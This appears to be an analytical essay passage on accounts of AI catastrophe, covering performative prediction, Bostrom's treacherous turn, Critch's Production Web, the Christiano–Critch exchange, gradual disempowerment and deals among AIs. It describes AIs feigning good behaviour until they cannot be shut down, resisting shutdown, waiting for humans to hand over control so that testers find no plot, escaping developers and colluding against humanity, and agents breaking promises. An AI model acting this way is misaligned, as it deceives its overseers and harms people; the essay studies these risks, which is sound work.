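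Control can work where prediction fails. In the logistic map at r = 4, a population at exactly 0.75 stays there, but any small deviation roughly doubles each generation. Suppose a manager measures the population every generation to within 0.001 and adds or removes animals to bring the measured value back to 0.75. The true population then stays within about 0.002 of 0.75. The manager needs to predict only one generation ahead, even though the population would be unpredictable after 20 generations if left alone.

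The manager has to keep measuring and intervening, and animals don't study the manager. An AI that steered a society this way would need continuous access to it, which would give people many chances to notice and respond. But a planner might get rid of whatever it couldn't predict. For example, a government that can't forecast protests can make the country easier to model by banning them, though this makes life there worse.

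Keeping options open is another substitute for foresight. Suppose a planner must prepare for one of two equally likely outcomes. Committing now gains it 10 if it guesses right and nothing otherwise, an average of 5. If it can give up 2 to delay the choice until it knows the outcome, it nets 8 for certain. An agent that can't see far ahead therefore has more reason to acquire money, allies or computing power, which are useful in many futures, so poor forecasting ability is not entirely reassuring.

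*Complexity no Bar to AI* also argues that small advantages add up. Branwen calculates from the players' ratings that the best chess program of 2016 would score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. A player with a much smaller edge, who wins 51 per cent of games with no draws, would win only 52 per cent of five-game matches but about 98 per cent of 10,000-game matches.

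Repetition helps only when the planner can withstand some losses. A plan that needs all 20 of its steps to succeed, each with a 95 per cent chance, works only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Small edges are therefore more useful for gradually accumulating wealth or influence than for a single elaborate coup.

AI forecasters already seem to be making money from small edges. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, although people hear more about such successes than about the bots that lost money. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, has gained 6 per cent on $100,000 since June. One of Preseen's founders expects AI forecasting systems to dominate prediction markets soon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. These profits may not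 last if that happens, because each system would have to find mistakes made mostly by other AI systems.

### Measuring the power to steer

Researchers in machine learning have developed a way to describe forecasts that alter their own subject. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues let the data depend on the model that someone deploys. They call a model's average error on the data it brings about its performative risk:

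PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes once people respond to that model, and ℓ measures the error on an outcome z. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it produces leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model when people's response is weak enough. For a forecast scored by squared error, a change in the forecast must shift the average outcome by less than that change, which is true of turnout but not of the crop market.

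The stable forecast and the optimal one can be very different. Suppose that turnout equals 0.1 + 0.8 × forecast, and the forecaster's error for each citizen is (f − y)², where f is the forecast and y is 1 if the citizen votes and 0 if not. A forecast of 50 per cent comes true, and retraining would settle on it, but the average error is 0.25 because half the citizens vote and half don't. If the forecaster announces 100 per cent, turnout rises to 90 per cent. That forecast is ten points too high, but the average error falls to 0.10 because more citizens make the same choice.

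A forecaster that ignores its own impact stops at 50 per cent, while one that accounts for it pushes turnout towards an extreme. Rewarding an AI for accuracy could therefore reward it for steering people, even if nobody wanted that. To learn to steer people, an AI would need enough influence to affect the results and enough varied experience to notice its effect. Tournament bots have almost no influence on the elections and oil prices they predict, so we can learn little about this danger from their scores.

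Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a direct measure of such influence in *Performative Power*. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by changing its algorithm, within a specified set of changes. In the original turnout example, a forecaster that normally announces 57 per cent could cut turnout to 40 per cent by announcing zero. If everyone responds in the same direction, its performative power is about 17 percentage points. If half the public follows a rival that still announces 57 per cent, it drops to about 9 points.

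In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, a monopoly has the most performative power. Personalizing what each person sees increases that power, while competition and alternatives outside the market reduce it. A firm with very little performative power can do no better than optimize for people as they already are.

This measure separates the ability to steer people from the ability to predict them. Whoever wrote the messages in the road experiment had a great deal of performative power without needing an elaborate model of traffic, while a skilled forecaster with no audience may have none. A capable planner might well use its forecasting skill to gain that kind of position, but its influence would still depend on whom it reached and what alternatives they had.

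## The dispute over AI catastrophe: one planner or many interacting systems

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe disagree about whether one planner would be responsible. Some expect a single AI to outwit everyone else and take control. Others expect people to lose control through the interactions of many AIs, companies and governments, none of which wanted that result. If the argument that planning breaks complex-systems models is right, complex-systems research has little to offer on the first kind of catastrophe. It might also have little to offer on the second, if very capable AIs can agree to avoid outcomes that none of them wants.

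### One system that out-plans everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the first account in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an AI much more intelligent than people might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to dominate the world. Until then it would have reason to behave well, because people could still switch it off. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when it stops pretending.

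*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains that such accounts often rest on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals call for many of the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's standard example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills people to stop them from switching it off, or to make paperclips from their bodies.

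Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods can't reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend, and that a superintelligent AI with other goals would defeat humanity. They claim to know the outcome without knowing how it would happen, just as someone can predict that a chess champion will beat an amateur without predicting the moves.

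None of this requires an AI that can forecast the whole world. An AI that prepares in secret and acts only once gives its opponents no chance to practise against it. If it then gains a lead, it can use that lead to stop anyone from catching up, which ends co-adaptation before it has much effect. Premise 5 of the argument from planning, that a capable planner's aims and abilities determine the outcome, is most plausible in this case.

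Feedback matters even in this account. In Kasirzadeh's analysis, the AI uses computing power to become more capable, then uses that capability to get more computing power. Close connections between markets, factories and power grids spread its influence, and nothing limits it the way scarce prey limits the number of predators. Without emergence-based reasoning, it would be hard to explain why the AI's lead should grow at all.

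In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts listed several doubts about the argument for AI catastrophe. People dominate other animals largely because they cooperate and pass on knowledge, so an AI cleverer than any one person might still be weaker than humanity. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Even the most intelligent player can't beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, and parts of politics or war might be more like that than like Go. The AI would also face people equipped with powerful AI tools that have no aims of their own. Grace added that the argument for catastrophe seems to imply that corporations, which outperform individuals and don't fully share human goals, should already have destroyed us.

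Her point about cooperation is weaker against an AI that runs as thousands of copies, because copies can share knowledge too, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Her point about tools is stronger, but it depends on who has comparable tools when the AI acts. We can't determine that by studying one AI, because it depends on how AI spreads through an economy.

### The Production Web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch offers an alternative in which no single system is to blame. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps, such as a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. A commenter who had advised on the post, tkgilbert, wrote that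 in such cases people's roles and the structure of the market explain the outcome better than the choices of particular firms.

Critch's main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into software that advises managers, and managers soon let it run their staff directly. Companies that automate more of their decisions negotiate faster, so the rest have to follow or fall behind. The most automated companies work in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing. They trade more and more with one another until they need nothing from other companies. Critch calls this group the Production Web. One company in the group develops software that does engineers' work and can improve the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies replace nearly all their workers with software and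 robots, and give the departing workers generous payments.

Customers get cheap goods, so nobody can easily show in court that the companies do harm. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records to audit. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely placating them. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies' facilities too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, and humanity dies out.

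In a second version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep their customers, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster. Every version ends the same way, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure replacing slow producers with fast ones, regardless of who they are.

The versions illustrate Critch's idea but aren't evidence for it, since he chose how each one ends. One commenter who admired the post doubted that the economy adopts the most efficient method as reliably as Critch assumes. Large firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to automation. The story is still a useful test of the argument from planning, because its software plans and negotiates well, yet the catastrophe is emergent.

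### Slow loss of influence and accumulating crises

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because economies and states can't function without people. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of its output has gone to pay for labour. If AI does most of the work, most people lose the income that makes companies cater to them.

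Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and they tend to be less responsive to citizens. Norway is an exception, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But it still needed Norwegians to run its government and army, and a state with enough AI might not need people for either.

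A healthy government could try to correct an unhealthy economy by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economy would serve people only as long as the government did. Meanwhile, companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to weaken opposition, and all of this can happen without any AI seeking power.

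Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, in which one event ends or permanently cripples civilization, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She illustrates the second kind with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed trust in public information, and household devices are full of security holes. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and they end up at war.

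One objection is that many civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. That connectedness is a good reason to think a collapse could spread everywhere, but it doesn't explain why nobody would recover, and most economies did recover from the pandemic.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual accounts, including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The assumption looks doubtful in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where blackouts and rival trading blocs would presumably also disrupt the supply of computer chips. It fits better with the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the economy could keep booming while people lost influence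 over it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of failures and sorts them by the agents' incentives. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, like the AI drivers that all crowded onto one road. Agents with different goals may fight. Agents may also cooperate in ways other people don't want, as in a price cartel. These categories apply to both planners and rule-followers. Smarter AIs may not solve the problem by cooperating, because better cooperation reduces the first two kinds of failure but makes the third more likely.

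### Christiano's objection and Critch's reply

Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their users or owners want), challenged Critch in the comments under the post. He thought Critch's story could happen only if the AIs betrayed their owners. He wasn't defending the single-planner account. As Kulveit and colleagues note, he had argued in 2019 that a sudden takeover was unlikely and a "slow-rolling catastrophe" was a more realistic danger.

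Christiano argued that competition forces companies to produce but doesn't force them to value production for its own sake. People also work and save under competitive pressure, then spend the money on things they want. He asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would ever stop benefiting them. If oxygen ran short, such an AI would work as hard to secure oxygen as it did to build factories. If it saw a disaster coming, it would warn the board, and AIs at other companies would have the same reason to warn theirs. He expected coordination among reasonably well-aligned AIs to be much like coordination among people, so he saw no need for a special field of research on it.

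Critch replied that the board might already have given up such meetings. In his scenario, an AI chief executive consults the board regularly at first. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to make decisions without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival companies are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never manage to agree to stop together. The AI does what its board asks at each step, and the company still drifts away from what anyone wanted.

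Christiano didn't accept that this AI was aligned. He argued that someone who takes your property and returns it only when you check up on them every day isn't on your side. He considered it a standard example of misalignment for an AI to keep a board satisfied from one decision to the next while drifting further from what the board really wants.

Critch and Christiano disagreed partly about what "aligned" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect. Suppose each decision preserves 99.99 per cent of the owners' influence. After 10,000 decisions, about 37 per cent is left (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and after a million, almost none. But this assumes that the losses compound and that nobody corrects them. An AI aligned in Christiano's sense would help its owners notice the loss and reverse it.

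Another commenter thought the real disagreement might be over how hard it is to check an AI. If a small team can check one in a couple of days, boards that skip the checks are mainly responding to competition, and regulators could require the checks. If checking takes a large fraction of the work that went into training the AI, it makes more sense to call the AI misaligned.

They also disagreed about how much competitive advantage companies gain by neglecting people. Christiano thought it was tiny. Suppose that owners' wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of their income they save. If the average owner saves a fraction S, a particular owner saves s, and the whole economy grows by a factor G, that owner's share of the world's wealth is multiplied by

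G^(s/S − 1)

Christiano imagined an average owner who saves 99 per cent and another who saves 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that the second owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. On these assumptions it would fall by only 31 per cent, which strengthens his point. But an owner who saved only half would keep about 1 per cent of the original share. Human needs would take up a small part of income once the economy was enormously rich, but a much larger part at the start. Critch's main concern was this early period, when a small lead might decide who survives.

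Critch described two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares mainly about efficiency develops within the first culture and makes it more productive. The second tolerates a similar group to keep up, and eventually these groups push the original cultures aside. Critch suggested that the groups would coordinate well because their goals are simple and alike. Christiano asked what form the coordination would take. He argued that an American company that gave its best methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, so competition should eliminate the generous companies. Critch answered that two monopolies could agree to lower the prices they charge each other if both benefited, but he didn't give the detailed example Christiano wanted, and they left the matter unsettled.

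A different reader pointed out that even an AI that faithfully serves its company may not serve the company's shareholders. A company can raise its share price by polluting the air its shareholders breathe, or by ruining another company in which they also hold shares. Christiano would presumably call an AI that did this misaligned, but companies might buy it anyway. Critch expected companies to deploy AI as soon as it was reliable enough to give them an advantage, even though human survival may require it to be much more reliable.

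Christiano seems right that the story needs AIs that do much less for their owners than they could, and Critch seems right that competition could lead owners to accept such AIs. A newsletter summary of the exchange concluded that the story is plausible only when poor alignment and competitive pressure occur together, so a good solution to either problem would make it much less likely. Emergence-based reasoning remains useful on this view, because competition still helps explain why companies settled for poorly aligned AI.

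In the same discussion, Critch put the chance that a race of this kind would lead to human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, and the chance that a single system would take over the world at 3 per cent or less. Kulveit and colleagues report that by 2024 he put the chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control at 50 per cent. These estimates are personal judgements and do not come from a testable model.

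### Whether capable AIs would make a deal

A defender of the strong version of the argument from planning can accept Critch's story but reply that sufficiently capable AIs would see the bad outcome coming and make a deal to prevent it. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher who commented on the post, suggested that even uncooperative AIs have a reason to rewrite themselves as cooperative ones if there is some chance that others will do the same. People with aligned AIs could also ask them to design better ways to cooperate.

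*AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published as a story in April 2025, includes such a deal. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs have each escaped their developers' control. They propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. People welcome the treaty as the end of an arms race, but the two AIs designed it to serve themselves, and the successor eventually kills nearly everyone.

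Such deals follow the same logic as deals between human states. Suppose two equally strong AIs are competing for resources worth 100, and a war between them would destroy 20. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why rational states sometimes fight anyway, and two of his reasons apply here.

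One obstacle to a deal is that the parties may misjudge each other's strength. If each AI believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 from war (0.7 × 80), and no division of 100 gives both of them that much. They could correct the misjudgment by revealing their strengths, but a secret weapon is less useful once the other side knows about it. A deal therefore needs a way to verify each side's strength without revealing too much.

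The other problem is commitment. Suppose the AIs are equal today, but one will be strong enough next year to win 90 per cent of the time. The weaker AI could then expect only 8 from war (0.1 × 80), so the stronger one could demand almost everything else. The weaker AI therefore does better by fighting now for an expected 40, unless the stronger one can make a promise it cannot break.

AIs might overcome both problems more easily than states can. Two AIs could inspect each other's code, or hand control to a successor that both have checked, like Consensus-1. But a modern AI consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can yet reliably read its goals from them. Inspection is also dangerous, because a rival with a copy of an AI can look for its weaknesses, as KataGo's attackers did.

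An agreement among more AIs can also fail in more ways. Two AIs need only one agreement, but 1,000 AIs form 499,500 pairs, any of which might quarrel or make a side deal. Pricing agents had more trouble sustaining high prices once there were more than three of them. Current agents also break their promises, as Claude Opus 5 did when it ran a vending-machine business.

Carl Shulman, who sided with Christiano in the discussion of Critch's post, thought there would be few enough parties to coordinate. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced a large part of the world's output in 2021 and dominated AI and computing even more. He argued that leaders with honest AI advisers would learn that an unregulated race might kill them, and that they could force smaller players to stop. He compared this to avoiding nuclear war, which governments have managed so far, rather than to slowing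 climate change, where each country gains from leaving the effort to others. He conceded that this could change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

Having only two parties doesn't guarantee safety. In another of Critch's stories, two countries build systems that monitor each other's weapons and retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. A commenter imagined a version in which each country's AI honestly believes a hair-trigger threat is the best strategy and persuades its leaders. Shulman replied that an AI trusted with nuclear weapons should be able to forecast this danger and warn about it. The commenter wasn't as sure that leaders would notice if an AI lacked this ability, since one that excels at other tasks might seem equally good at forecasting.

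If the AIs make a deal, they choose the outcome together, so it isn't emergent. This is a serious argument that complex-systems models would explain less in a world of very capable planners. However, the terms would depend on what each party could expect without a deal, which depends on who controls the chips, factories and weapons.

A deal that is good for the AIs may also be terrible for people, as it is in *AI 2027*. In the fastest of Critch's stories, three automated organizations covering the Earth with factories avoid a conflict by dividing the planet between them. Humanity still dies out, because it wasn't a party to the agreement. The organizations evidently don't trust the deal much, since they also fortify their territories in case of a later war.

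### A planner that exploits a drift it did not cause

The two accounts are compatible. Kulveit and colleagues expect that once one part of society stops serving people, someone will use it to weaken the others, much as tobacco companies used their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. They add that AIs may be better than people at finding opportunities to do this. In this mixed account, a planner exploits a drift it didn't start, as the blockbusting speculators did.

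In Critch's fastest story, a company releases software for organizations that negotiate and trade without human managers. By the ninetieth day, many of these organizations can predict how human institutions will respond. One sets up anonymous news sites and publishes true information on them, timed so that companies will be more willing to do business with the organization. Others copy the method. One organization gives away houses, cars and yachts, partly so that homeowners won't call for regulation as house prices fall. These are deliberate plans, but they work because companies are already competing for cheaper suppliers and governments are slow to oppose something popular.

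Kasirzadeh's scenario also needs a deliberate act, although she presents the scenario as an alternative to the decisive kind of catastrophe. The cyberattack that sets off the collapse is coordinated across three continents, so somebody presumably planned it. The same attack might have caused only a brief disruption in a healthier society, so how capable a planner has to be depends on the condition of the society it attacks.

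This would give a patient AI a reason to wait. Suppose an attempt to seize power would have a 1 per cent chance of success while people run the power grids, courts and armies, and a 30 per cent chance once AIs run them. An AI that expected this change could be helpful for several years and let companies and governments hand over control themselves. Testers would find very few signs of a plot, because the AI would need to do almost no plotting. But the same change would also give power to other AIs, some of which might oppose the takeover. An AI that waits also risks being replaced by a newer model before its chance comes.

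### What each account implies for policy

If the main danger is one system, the priority is to stop anyone from building it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to work on superintelligence, with governments monitoring the chips needed to train it. Kasirzadeh suggests that decisive risks call for controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response.

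For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. She would combine central oversight of the most advanced AI with distributed monitoring of everything else. Regulators would need to recognize when damage was approaching a critical threshold, but nobody yet knows where the thresholds are.

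Critch also recommends that developers try to give every AI a strong aversion to harming humanity, and that governments reduce the competitive pressure that makes companies cut corners. He argues that it is sometimes easier to change a whole group's plan than to persuade one member to abandon it. A company that slows down alone loses business, but each company loses much less if they all agree to slow down. Competition law may hinder such an agreement, because it can look like a cartel.

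Kulveit and colleagues suggest first tracking AI's share of national income, separately from that of labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions, tax the income that AI generates, and limit what AIs can own. These rules would mean giving up some of the wealth that AI could create, so companies have an incentive to evade them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. They also propose AI delegates that would represent ordinary people in negotiations too fast for humans to follow, which might give people a say in any bargain among AIs. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

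Some recent proposals would create institutions for AIs. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) starts from the possibility that very general abilities will first appear in groups of cooperating agents rather than in one system. It proposes that agents trade in markets partly or wholly separate from the human economy, with audits, reputation records and human oversight. *Institutional AI* proposes publishing rules for agents and having a separate program detect violations and impose penalties. In its simulated markets, enforced rules reduced collusion, while instructions not to collude had no reliable effect.

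Such institutions work better on planners than instructions do, because they change what an agent gains by misbehaving and don't rely on its goodwill. But a capable planner would look for gaps in the rules or try to influence whoever enforces them, so designers would need to search for exploits in advance, as Arthur recommends for economic policies. Separation can also fail, as it did with OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

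The accounts have conflicting implications for how many AI projects there should be. If the main danger is a race, it helps to have only two or three tightly controlled projects, because there are fewer parties to any agreement and fewer systems to watch. But a planner that gained control of one of those projects would already have much of what it needed to take over. With many projects, each has less power and rivals are more likely to notice and resist a takeover, but competition is harder to restrain.
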